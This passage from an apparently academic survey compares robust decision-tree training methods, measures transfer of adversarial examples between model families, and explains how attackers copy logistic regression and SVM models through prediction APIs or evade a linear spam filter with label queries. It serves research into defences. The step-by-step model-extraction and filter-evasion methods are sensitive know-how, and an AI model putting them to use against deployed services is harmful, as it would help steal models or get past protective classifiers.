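This doesn't work for gradient boosting, where every example has its own derivatives and counting examples is not enough. Chen and colleagues therefore check just four cases: no examples move, all examples within reach move left, all of them move right, or all of them switch sides. They use the lowest of the four gains, which is fast but can make a split look safer than it is. If the 5 negatives on the left and the 15 positives on the right were also within reach in the example, the adversary would do best to leave them in place and move the others.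 None of the four cases allows that combination, so the worst of them gives an impurity of 0.36, while the adversary can actually reach 0.47.

Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replace the search with a formula. Their algorithm, GROOT, uses the fact that Gini gain is zero when

$$\frac{\text{positives on the left}}{\text{all positives}}=\frac{\text{negatives on the left}}{\text{all negatives}}.$$

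GROOT finds the counts on this line that are closest to the original ones, rounds them, and adjusts any count that the adversary could not reach. The calculation takes the same time however many examples are near the threshold. The adjustment can miss the exact worst case; in the example, it gives an impurity of 0.466 instead of 0.473. GROOT also tries thresholds at a distance of $\varepsilon$ from each example, because that is where an example comes within the adversary's reach.

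Both methods send an example near a threshold to only one side of the split, even though a perturbation could move it to the other. Later splits on the other side therefore ignore that example.

TREANT, by Calzavara and colleagues, uses a condition called attack invariance to prevent deeper splits from making the tree less robust. It also chooses splits by directly minimising a loss under attack rather than an impurity score. The user describes the attacker with rules about which features can change, by how much and at what cost, which makes TREANT flexible. However, it computes all the possible attacks before training, which makes it very slow.

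Splitting criteria may not need to simulate attacks. For trees that detect malicious inputs, Buijs (2020), in *Improving the robustness of decision trees in security-sensitive setting*, designed criteria that instead target properties of the tree, such as the distance between its malicious leaves and the region it labels benign. Compared with the best existing method, the most successful version was on average 5.5 per cent less robust but 3.17 per cent more accurate for single trees. For random forests it was slightly better on both measures. These results are for attackers who can make changes of any size but try to keep the L1 distance small, so they provide little evidence about robustness under an L-infinity limit.

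### Boosting with a guarantee

Boosted ensembles need a different approach, because an attacker changes the input once and every tree receives the same changed input. An earlier defence by Kantchelian and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data at each round of boosting. This made the ensemble more robust to changes in a few features but less robust in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first few trees, trained before many adversarial examples had been added, remained a weak point.

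In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) minimise the worst-case loss of the whole ensemble. They begin with stumps, which are trees with a single split, so each depends on only one feature. An L-infinity attacker can change each feature independently, so the worst case for the ensemble is the sum of the worst cases for each feature. An algorithm can find these exactly by checking the intervals between thresholds.

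For deeper trees, the method finds the worst-case score for each tree separately and adds up these scores. The total can be too pessimistic. Suppose a positive example has a feature value of 0.5, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.2. One tree gives a score of +2 up to 0.6 and −1 above that. Another gives −1 below 0.4 and +2 at 0.4 or above. The attacker can lower either score but not both, so the prediction is safe because the total is never below +1, even though adding the separate worst cases gives −2.

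Because the estimate is pessimistic, any prediction it certifies is robust. Each new tree also lowers the upper bound on the training loss under attack. The bound was almost exact for the ensembles that Andriushchenko and Hein trained to minimise it. On handwritten 2s and 6s, for example, it guaranteed a robust accuracy of 95.9 per cent, and the true figure was 96.2 per cent.

### The size of the effect

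Comparing trees grown with ordinary and robust splitting criteria isolates the effect of the training objective better than most of the experiments on neural networks do. Researchers can also calculate the robust accuracy of these trees exactly, so a weak attack can't inflate it.

Vos and Verwer's 2020 paper has the cleanest comparison. They grew single trees to a maximum depth of 4 on 14 datasets and let the attacker change every feature by up to 0.1. The ordinary trees used Gini impurity, GROOT and the four-case method of Chen and colleagues used worst-case Gini impurity, and TREANT minimised squared error under attack. Since Gini impurity is itself a minimised squared error, the methods differ mainly in whether training anticipated the attack. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for six of the datasets and the average over all 14.

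| Dataset | Ordinary Gini | Four-case method | TREANT | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 34.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Spam emails | 34.0 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 87.4 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 71.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| Diabetes | 72.0 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 |
| Blood transfusion | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Sonar | 4.9 | 33.6 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| Average of 14 | 55.9 | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.9 |

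Splitting criteria that anticipate the attack raised average robust accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while the three robust methods differed by only 2 points. All four kinds of tree had good accuracy on unperturbed inputs. GROOT was about a hundred times faster than TREANT, so there is little reason to use TREANT unless its more detailed rules are needed to describe the attacker's abilities.

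Some failures don't show up in the averages. On the sonar data, none of the trees beat a classifier that always predicts the more common class, despite a gain of up to 45 points over ordinary Gini. With two classes, such a classifier is right at least half the time, and no attacker can change its answer.

Andriushchenko and Hein made a similar comparison for boosted trees of depth 4, all trained with exponential loss. Each cell gives accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

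| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary | Chen and colleagues | Andriushchenko and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3 / 19.0 | 99.3 / 86.9 | 99.3 / 93.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3 / 44.8 | 77.9 / 59.7 | 72.7 / 64.3 |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 96.6 / 62.4 | 89.8 / 75.8 | 93.1 / 78.7 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 99.6 / 10.4 | 99.5 / 93.1 | 99.3 / 96.2 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 98.3 / 0.2 | 96.9 / 86.8 | 96.4 / 92.0 |
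| Two traffic signs | 8/255 | 99.1 / 94.0 | 98.5 / 90.3 | 97.4 / 95.3 |
| Average of 8 | | 94.5 / 38.6 | 93.8 / 82.6 | 93.0 / 87.2 |

Adversarial training, which doesn't change the splitting criterion, averaged 78.5 per cent robust accuracy but had the lowest ordinary accuracy, at 92.0 per cent. A robust criterion can also reduce robustness. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues' method made the ensemble less robust than ordinary boosting did, perhaps because of its four-case approximation.

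On the handwritten digits, the improvement comes from the choice of thresholds. More than 80 per cent of pixels in these images are completely black or white, with values of 0 or 1. Ordinary boosting often placed thresholds very close to 0 or 1, where a slight change in brightness can push a pixel across them. Andriushchenko and Hein's method placed almost all of them between 0.3 and 0.7, so an attacker who can change a black or white pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push it across them.

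Results from different papers are hard to combine, even for the same dataset. On the diabetes data, Vos and Verwer's ordinary tree had a robust accuracy of 72.0 per cent at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but Andriushchenko and Hein's ordinary ensemble had only 44.8 per cent at $\varepsilon=0.05$. A boosted ensemble has many more thresholds than a single shallow tree, which could account for much of this gap. Chen and colleagues mostly report the average distance to the nearest adversarial example instead of robust accuracy. For single trees on the same data, their robust splitting criterion raised that distance from 0.060 to 0.203 and lowered ordinary accuracy from 74.7 to 68.8 per cent.

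### When robustness costs accuracy

A robust criterion lowers accuracy when the most informative thresholds lie in gaps that are narrow compared with $\varepsilon$, as feature A's does. Handwritten digits have a wide gap between black and white pixel values, and Chen and colleagues' boosted trees were 98.0 per cent accurate on all ten digits with or without the robust criterion. But the criterion reduced accuracy from 96.5 to 88.0 per cent on the RNA data and from 76.0 to 70.9 per cent on HIGGS.

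Some of this accuracy loss is avoidable. In Andriushchenko and Hein's experiment on the RNA data, Chen and colleagues' method lost 6.8 points of accuracy, while Andriushchenko and Hein's method lost 3.5 and was also more robust. Its accuracy still fell consistently as they increased $\varepsilon$.

Using a robust splitting score occasionally raises accuracy. On the ionosphere data, the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' single tree rose from 92.9 to 98.6 per cent. They suggest that the robust score acts as regularisation by avoiding thresholds in crowded areas. This is plausible, but the test set had only 70 examples, so the improvement amounts to four more correct predictions.

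### Tuned forests

Ordinary tree learners can do better if the developer tunes their settings for robustness. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) tuned each method for both accuracy and robust accuracy. They chose $\varepsilon$ for each dataset, aiming for a change that would fool an ordinary forest on about 10 per cent of the inputs it classified correctly. The table again gives accuracy, then robust accuracy.

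| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Robust boosted stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 0.00015 | 77 / 10 | 77 / 76 | 78 / 78 |
| Malware | 0.007 | 58 / 41 | 59 / 58 | 60 / 60 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92 / 83 | 94 / 92 | 92 / 90 |
| Wine | 0.05 | 97 / 86 | 97 / 86 | 94 / 83 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73 / 70 | 70 / 69 | 73 / 72 |
| Adult (income) | 0.0033 | 85 / 84 | 85 / 84 | 85 / 85 |

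GROOT made a clear difference on the first three datasets and none on the last three. The 66-point gain on payment fraud may be unusual, because the ordinary forest there was evidently much more fragile than the ones used to set $\varepsilon$. The attack fooled it on 87 per cent of the inputs it had classified correctly, far above the 10 per cent target. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can appear robust by mostly predicting the most common class. In three rows, the boosted stumps have equal accuracy and robust accuracy. A constant prediction would produce this result, but so could a model using only features with wide gaps.

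Training the stumps with Andriushchenko and Hein's method took 47 minutes on the fraud data, compared with 2.5 seconds for the GROOT forest and 0.3 seconds for the ordinary one. On the ionosphere data, TREANT took 48 minutes and GROOT half a second. But GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. A developer who checks robust accuracy while tuning has to verify the forest repeatedly, which cancels some of GROOT's speed advantage.

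### Optimal trees as a check on greedy splitting

All the single-tree methods above choose one split at a time, so they could miss a more robust tree. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) measured how much this matters using ROCT, a method that optimises all the splits of a tree together, up to a chosen depth. ROCT minimises the adversarial 0-1 loss, which counts an example as an error if any leaf within the attacker's reach predicts the wrong class. The 0-1 loss works badly as a criterion for individual splits, but ROCT applies it only to the whole tree.

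Greedy splitting can fail completely. Suppose positive examples fill the top-left and bottom-right quarters of a square, and negative examples fill the other two. A single split down the middle leaves both classes evenly mixed on each side, so its gain is zero, although two levels of splits would separate them perfectly. GROOT and TREANT found no good tree for data like this, but ROCT found the best one.

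Greedy splitting did much better on real datasets. Where the solver could prove it had found the best tree, GROOT's robust accuracy on the training data was usually within 5 per cent of the optimum, and about 13 per cent below it in the worst case. On test data from eight datasets, with three perturbation sizes each, the average robust accuracies of GROOT, TREANT and six versions of ROCT all lay between 69.2 and 73.5 per cent. The best was a version of ROCT that started from GROOT's tree and improved it for up to 30 minutes. Greedy splitting therefore loses far less robustness than ignoring the attacker does, at least for small trees. On most datasets, ROCT could prove optimality only for trees up to a depth of 2.

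Vos and Verwer also calculate a limit on the robust accuracy of any two-class model, whatever its family or objective. The limit depends on pairs of examples from opposite classes that the attacker can move to the same point, as in the earlier two-example problem. An algorithm forms as many such pairs as possible, using each example at most once, and each pair causes at least one error. The eight-point dataset has one such pair at $\varepsilon=0.05$, because the positive example with a low value of B is only 0.02 from the negatives. No classifier can therefore exceed a robust accuracy of 87.5 per cent, which the single split on B achieves.

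The limit also casts doubt on an explanation in the GROOT paper. Ordinary and robust trees were equally robust on the blood transfusion data, and Vos and Verwer originally attributed this to features with widely separated values. Their later calculation indicates that, at the same perturbation size, no model can do better on this dataset than always predicting the more common class.

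## Transfer between models trained on different objectives

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. The attacker needs only a substitute model vulnerable to some of the same input changes as the target, not the target's gradients or thresholds. If models trained on different objectives were vulnerable to different changes, a developer could block these attacks by choosing an unusual objective.

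The attacker collects labeled inputs of the kind the target classifies and trains a substitute on them. They then run a white-box attack against the substitute and submit the resulting examples to the target. The two models' decision boundaries rarely coincide, so an example that only just crosses the substitute's boundary may not cross the target's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* therefore recommends using the whole permitted change to the input to make the substitute as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

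### Labelling data through queries

An attacker without labelled data can get labels from the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, began with 100 images of handwritten digits and queried the target for the label of each. They trained a first substitute on these labels, then made a new image from each old one:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\lambda\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \hat f_{\tilde y}(x)\bigr).$$

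Here $\tilde y$ is the label the target returned and $\hat f_{\tilde y}$ is the substitute's output for that class. The formula moves every pixel by $\lambda$ in the direction that changes this output fastest. Papernot and colleagues then queried the target for labels for the new images, retrained the substitute and repeated the process.

The training set doubles in each round, so three rounds take 800 queries and six take 6,400. A variant that adds only 400 images per round after the third cuts the total for six rounds to 2,000. This variant also switches the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds.

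They tested the attack on a digit classifier they trained through Amazon's automated service. The classifier was 92.17 per cent accurate on ordinary test images. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples it misclassified when the attack could change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Queries | Neural network substitute | Logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 |
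| 2,000 | 95.68 | 95.83 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 |

Amazon's service used logistic regression, as did the second substitute. That substitute did better than the neural network with 800 queries, but its advantage disappeared with more, perhaps because the network needed more training data. Against a Google classifier of unknown type, a logistic regression substitute achieved 88.94 per cent after 800 queries.

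The attack works without knowledge of the target's objective. But a change of 0.3 is about 77 brightness levels out of 255, far more than the 8 levels in most of the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well attacks with small changes would work.

### Transfer across model families

Papernot and colleagues also measured transfer between a neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by its closest training examples. A sixth target output the most common prediction of the other five. The table gives the main results as percentages of adversarial examples that fooled the target.

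| Examples made on | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SVM | 91.43 |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42 |
| Logistic regression | Vote of the five models | 44.14 |
| Range over the models attacked | Decision tree | 47.20 to 89.29 |
| Range over the models attacked | Neural network | 0.82 to 38.27 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier was also fairly resistant to adversarial examples made on other kinds of model. Examples made on logistic regression transferred better than those made on the network, except when the network itself was the target.

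Transfer doesn't seem to depend on whether the two models share a loss. Logistic regression and the network both output class probabilities, which developers normally fit with cross-entropy, yet at most 38.27 per cent of the adversarial examples made for logistic regression fooled the network. Far more of them fooled the SVM, which is usually trained with hinge loss but is linear like logistic regression. They also transferred well to the tree, which differs from logistic regression in both its loss and the kind of boundary it learns.

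In the experiment, the changes used to make adversarial examples had an average L1 size of 11.5 per cent for the network, logistic regression and the SVM, compared with 1.05 per cent for the tree. A low success rate for examples made on the tree could therefore be due to their smaller changes.

Papernot and colleagues tested transfer between models of the same type by training five of each type on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Examples transferred between logistic regression models at rates above 94 per cent, and between networks at rates of at least 49 per cent. The SVMs were more resistant to each other's examples, which the researchers suggest could be due to their large margins. However, the attack on the SVMs used a different method and perturbation size from the attack on logistic regression, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hinge loss.

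In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) offer a geometric explanation for transfer. They estimate that adversarial examples occupy a connected region spanning about 25 dimensions, and find that regions with more dimensions are more likely to overlap between models. But two models can be vulnerable in different directions. On a variant of the MNIST digits described in the paper, adversarial examples do not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one, which can use products of pixel values.

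### Gradient size, alignment and variability

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* turns this idea about directions into a formula. Let $\hat\ell$ be the substitute's loss at an input and $\ell$ the target's. An L2 attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ moves the input along the substitute's gradient. If the target's loss is close to linear over this distance, it rises by about

$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell\cdot\nabla_x\ell}{\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|_2}=\varepsilon\,S\,R,$$

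where

$$S=\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2,\qquad R=\frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell\cdot\nabla_x\ell}{\|\nabla_x\hat\ell\|_2\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2}.$$

The gradient size $S$ measures how fast the target's loss can rise. The gradient alignment $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the substitute's gradient and the target's. It equals 1 in a white-box attack, where the substitute is the target, and 0 when the gradients are at right angles.

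The third quantity is the variability of the substitute's loss when the attacker retrains it on different samples $D$ of the same kind of data:

$$V=\mathbb E_D[\hat\ell^{\,2}]-\mathbb E_D[\hat\ell\,]^2.$$

If $V$ is high, an attack may exploit peculiarities of one training sample that the target doesn't share.

The paper warns against comparing $S$ or $V$ across learning algorithms. In its experiments, weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model. $S$ and $V$ both depend on the scale of a model's scores, but rescaling the scores does not change the model's decision boundary.

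The alignment $R$ does not depend on the scale of either model, so attackers can use it to compare substitutes from different families. For two linear models, $R$ is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. In that case, a change computed on the substitute must be $1/R$ times as long as the input's distance to the target's decision boundary to fool the target.

### Regularisation matters more than the loss

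The same paper tested transfer on handwritten 8s and 9s. The models were the weakly and strongly regularised SVMs and logistic regressions described earlier, ridge classifiers (linear models trained with square loss and an L2 penalty), and small neural networks trained with cross-entropy. The attacker trained each substitute on 5,900 images that the target had not been trained on, and did not query the target.

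This is one of the few experiments that compare hinge, logistic and square loss within a single model family. The table gives the percentage error rates of weakly regularised targets on examples changed by an L2 distance of up to 2. Without an attack, all four error rates were between 1 and 3 per cent.

| Substitute | SVM | Logistic | Ridge | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, weak | 27 | 25 | 24 | 12 |
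| SVM, strong | 80 | 82 | 88 | 68 |
| Logistic, weak | 39 | 40 | 46 | 19 |
| Logistic, strong | 63 | 66 | 76 | 43 |
| Ridge, weak | 23 | 21 | 46 | 8 |
| Ridge, strong | 52 | 51 | 89 | 26 |
| Network, weak | 65 | 67 | 72 | 60 |
| Network, strong | 75 | 77 | 82 | 67 |

For SVM and logistic regression targets, using a substitute with the same loss as the target made almost no difference. Outside the ridge column, the error rates of these two targets are within 3 points of each other in every row. Regularising the substitute had a much larger effect. Adversarial examples made on a weakly regularised SVM fooled another SVM with the same settings only 27 per cent of the time. Strengthening the substitute's penalty raised this to 80 per cent.

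The gradient alignments follow the same pattern. Two weakly regularised SVMs trained on different images had an average alignment of 0.14, so their weight vectors were almost at right angles. Two strongly regularised SVMs had an average alignment of 0.88. By the formula for linear models, a transfer attack must change an image about seven times as much as a white-box attack between the weakly regularised SVMs, but 1.1 times as much between the strongly regularised ones. A strongly regularised SVM and a strongly regularised network had an alignment of 0.79, although they had different losses and belonged to different model families.

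Square loss is a partial exception. The strongly regularised ridge substitute caused an error rate of 89 per cent on the ridge target but only about 51 per cent on the other two linear targets. Ridge targets were easier to fool in general, but the gap was much larger with this substitute than with the others. One possible reason is that square loss penalises scores above 1, so examples far from the boundary keep affecting the direction of the weights.

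The strong SVM and the strong logistic regression have different penalty settings, so the table doesn't show that hinge loss produces better substitutes than logistic loss.

Across all pairs of differentiable models, the correlation between alignment and the success of a transfer attack relative to a white-box attack was 0.91 on the digits and 0.69 on Android malware. These correlations are high, but each model appears in many pairs, so they are based on less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would provide.

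### Random forests as targets

Small changes easily fooled random forests, whichever substitute the attacker used. With perturbations of L2 norm 1, adversarial examples from the weakly regularised ridge classifier caused errors on about 44 per cent of images when the target was a random forest, compared with 2 to 11 per cent for the other model types.

The researchers found a node in one tree that labelled an image "8" if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002 and "9" otherwise. The attack raised the pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the label from "9" to "8". As in the boosted trees for digits described earlier, the threshold was so close to black that almost any change to the background would cross it.

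This may be why the choice of substitute hardly mattered. The forest would also have two-class error rates near 50 per cent if it gave nearly every altered image the same label. Testing it on random changes of the same size would show how much of the increase in error depends on the substitute's gradients.

On the malware data, forests were much more robust. Each app had 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requested a particular permission, and the attacker could add up to 30 of them. An L2 attack on an image changes almost every pixel and can affect every tree, whereas adding a few features leaves many trees unaffected. The success of a transfer attack on a forest therefore depends heavily on which changes the attacker can make.

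### Models trained on the 0-1 loss

Hinge and logistic loss both keep rising as a prediction gets more wrong, so models trained on them might be expected to have similar boundaries. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*, made a more extreme comparison by training classifiers directly on the 0-1 loss. They used four models:

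| Model | Training loss | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | Hinge | None |
| Linear 0-1 model | 0-1 | None |
| Sigmoid network | Logistic | 20, with a smooth output between 0 and 1 |
| 0-1 network | 0-1 | 20, each outputting only +1 or −1 |

The 0-1 loss has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the 0-1 models were trained by random search. In each round on CIFAR-10, the algorithm picks 128 weights at random, tries changing each one by a fixed amount, and keeps the change that removes the most errors on part of the training data.

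The next table shows results for the first two classes of CIFAR-10, planes and cars. Each figure is the percentage of images that the target still classified correctly when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.0625, or 16 brightness levels.

| Examples made on | SVM | Sigmoid network | Linear 0-1 | 0-1 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.2 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 84.2 |
| SVM | 0 | 0.5 | 41.3 | 70.1 |
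| Sigmoid network | 0 | 0.4 | 43.5 | 63.7 |
| Linear 0-1 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 0.8 | 84.5 |
| 0-1 network | 81.7 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 66.9 |

Adversarial examples transferred almost perfectly between the SVM and the sigmoid network, despite their different losses and architectures. They were much less effective against the 0-1 models, and examples made on the linear 0-1 model barely affected any other model.

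### The outlier explanation

Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to outliers, which are training examples far on the wrong side of any reasonable boundary. Suppose one boundary misclassifies a single outlier by a wide margin, and another classifies the outlier correctly but narrowly misclassifies two other examples. The table gives the total loss on the misclassified examples in each case.

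| Score margins of the errors | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 6 | 5.01 |
| −0.5 and −0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.95 |

0-1 loss favours the boundary that makes fewer errors. Hinge and logistic loss can favour one that makes more errors, so a single outlier can tilt their boundaries in the same way. If the boundaries of the 0-1 model and the SVM point in different directions, a change to an input that crosses one may not cross the other.

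This would explain why transfer was easier on MNIST, where the models separate 0s from 1s almost perfectly and there are few outliers to tilt the boundary. Examples made on the SVM reduced the linear 0-1 model's accuracy to 8.1 per cent, lower than the SVM's own 11.9 per cent.

However, transfer in the other direction failed on MNIST too. Examples made on the linear 0-1 model left the SVM at 97 per cent accuracy. If the two boundaries were nearly the same, the attack should have worked in both directions. The MNIST attacks also changed each pixel by 0.3, almost five times as much as the CIFAR-10 attacks, which could account for much of the damage to the 0-1 model.

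MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white. To test whether this explained the easier transfer on MNIST, Xue and colleagues converted the CIFAR-10 pixels to 0 or 1. Transfer became harder, and the linear 0-1 model kept an accuracy of 73.9 per cent on adversarial examples made on the SVM. They conclude that outliers are the more likely cause. But the 0-1 model had also become more robust, with an accuracy of 62.4 per cent even on examples made on the model itself. The weaker transfer may therefore reflect greater robustness to changes of this size rather than a difference in the direction of the models' boundaries.

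### Random search and weak attacks

The random search may also explain the weak transfer. Many boundaries can make the same number of errors, and the 0-1 loss scores them all equally. Without a weight penalty, the search can stop at any of them. Xue and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on one linear 0-1 model barely affected another, even when both started from the same random seed. The two models agreed on most ordinary images but on far fewer adversarial ones.

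The 0-1 model's examples fail to transfer even to models trained on the same objective. Weakly regularised SVMs behaved similarly in the experiment on 8s and 9s. Both results make sense if a loosely constrained model gives weight to features that have little to do with the class. Attacking those features harms only that model, whereas attacking features that separate the classes harms most accurate models. This would also explain why SVM examples damaged the linear 0-1 model much more than its examples damaged the SVM.

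The objective still matters here because the 0-1 loss leaves the direction of the boundary undetermined, but the missing penalty and the search algorithm matter too. To separate their effects, an experimenter could choose the widest-margin boundary among those with equally few errors, then repeat the transfer test.

The results for the two networks are harder to interpret, because the networks differ in their hidden units as well as their loss. Each hidden unit of the 0-1 network outputs one of two values, so a small change to the input has no effect unless it moves at least one unit across its threshold. A network with the same hidden units but trained on logistic loss might resist transfer equally well.

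The white-box attack on the 0-1 network was also weak. It tries to push the input across each hidden unit's threshold in turn and doesn't search for combinations of units. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the network's accuracy to 66.9 per cent, while examples made on the sigmoid network reduced it to 63.7 per cent. On MNIST, the figures were 69.5 and 42.3 per cent. The white-box attack should have been stronger, so the last row of the CIFAR-10 table is weak evidence of whether better examples would transfer. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not be the most powerful.

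Another experiment used a substitute network, trained through queries, to attack the models. After 20 rounds, the 0-1 network was still 58 per cent accurate on planes and cars, compared with 7 per cent for the sigmoid network. Every target was a vote of 32 models, whereas the examples in the earlier white-box tests came from single models. The 0-1 voters came from separate random searches and could differ considerably, while the SVM and sigmoid voters were trained on resampled versions of the same data. The 0-1 voters were therefore probably more diverse, so an example that fooled some of them might not fool the majority.

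Even if the 0-1 network resists transfer, an attacker with query access can use the target's labels to search for the decision boundary directly, as HopSkipJump does. Xue and colleagues say there is no evidence that their models would withstand such an attack.

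## Recovering parameters and hyperparameters by solving equations

With some models, an attacker can go further than training a substitute and calculate the target's parameters from its replies. Logistic regression is the simplest case. Its score is linear, and it returns the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, so

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+b.$$

The attacker chose $x$ and received $p$, which leaves only the $d$ weights and the bias unknown. Each query gives one linear equation in these unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough if the equations are linearly independent.

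The table shows three queries to a model with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0.5$, first with probabilities to four decimal places and then rounded to two.

| Query | Unknowns | Probability | Log-odds | Rounded probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $b$ | 0.6225 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0) | $w_1+b$ | 0.9241 | 2.50 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| (0, 1) | $w_2+b$ | 0.3775 | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

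Subtracting the first row from the other two gives the exact weights, 2 and −1. With rounding, the attacker gets weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49. All three are about 2 per cent too small, so most of the error is in the scale, and the copy's boundary is rotated by less than a tenth of a degree.

Rounding causes larger errors in the log-odds when the model is confident. Rounding to two decimals can shift them by 0.02 at a probability of 0.5, but by up to 0.7 at 0.99. A query at (3, 0) would return 1.00, which gives infinite log-odds and no usable equation. The attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs near the boundary, and can average out the remaining error by sending more than $d+1$ queries.

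Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied two-class logistic regressions by solving equations. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy agreed with its target on all the inputs tested, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. At Google's prices at the time, an attack cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not on the number of training examples.

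Preprocessing makes the attack only slightly harder. By default, Amazon's service sorted each numerical feature's values into bins before applying the regression. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bins by varying one feature at a time and watching for jumps in the output. The service also let users leave features out and treated them as zero, so the attacker could isolate individual weights. The copies again matched their targets on every input tested.

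If a model with more than two classes computes its probabilities from exponentiated scores, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is still linear in the input. Tramèr and colleagues solved the equations numerically instead of taking these ratios. For a five-class model with 530 parameters, 265 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 99.96 per cent of test inputs, and 530 queries produced full agreement. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than training a copy on labels alone.

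### Raw scores and calibrated probabilities

A linear SVM also has a linear score. If a service returns that score, the attacker gets 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5 from the three queries above and doesn't need the logarithm. Training with hinge loss affects the values of $w$ and $b$, but the attacker recovers them with the same equations.

Developers who want probabilities from an SVM can add a calibration step. A common one, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, $A$ and $B$, so that

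$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(A f(x)+B)}}.$$

The log-odds are then $A\,w\cdot x+(Ab+B)$, which is still linear in $x$, so $d+1$ queries still suffice. With $A=1.5$ and $B=0.2$, the attacker in the example recovers weights of 3 and −1.5 and a bias of 0.95. The direction of the weights is exact, but the boundary may be slightly off because the SVM changes its prediction where $f(x)=0$, and the calibrated log-odds there are 0.2 rather than 0. If the service takes its labels from the SVM's score, the attacker can correct the bias by finding one point where the label changes.

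Isotonic calibration replaces the smooth curve with a step function, so most small changes to the input leave the probability unchanged. An attacker can still extract the model by searching for the points where the probability jumps, because each jump lies along a plane parallel to the decision boundary.

### Searching for the boundary with labels alone

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) showed how to recover a linear classifier that returns only labels. Their attacker, such as a spammer facing a filter, starts with one input from each class. In the same example, these are (0, 0), which the model labels positive, and (−1, 0), which it labels negative.

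1. Change the features of the positive input one at a time to match the negative input. The label flips when the first feature changes from 0 to −1, so that feature has a positive weight. Call this weight 1, since the scale is arbitrary.
2. Search between the two values by repeated halving. The label changes at −0.25, so the bias is 0.25.
3. Move the first feature one unit past the boundary, to −1.25.
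4. Change the second feature until the label flips back. This happens at −2, so two units of the second feature offset one unit of the first, and its weight is −0.5.

The result is $w=(1,-0.5)$ and $b=0.25$, half the true values. Label queries can't reveal the missing factor of two because it doesn't affect the labels, but an attacker can find adversarial examples without it.

Each binary search takes about 20 queries to locate the boundary to one part in a million. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, the whole attack needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as when the model returned probabilities. The original method also needs features that the attacker can vary continuously. Lowd and Meek proved that with yes-or-no features, even deciding whether a given feature can affect the label is NP-complete. Their spammer could still get past the filter with at most twice the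 minimum number of changes, without learning all the weights.

| Service returns | Logistic regression | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Exact, $d+1$ queries | Exact, $d+1$ queries |
| Smooth probability | Exact, $d+1$ queries | Exact up to calibration, $d+1$ queries |
| Label only | Up to scale, by search | Up to scale, by search |

For linear models, an attacker needs about fifty times as many queries when the probabilities are withheld, but switching from cross-entropy to hinge loss doesn't change the number needed.

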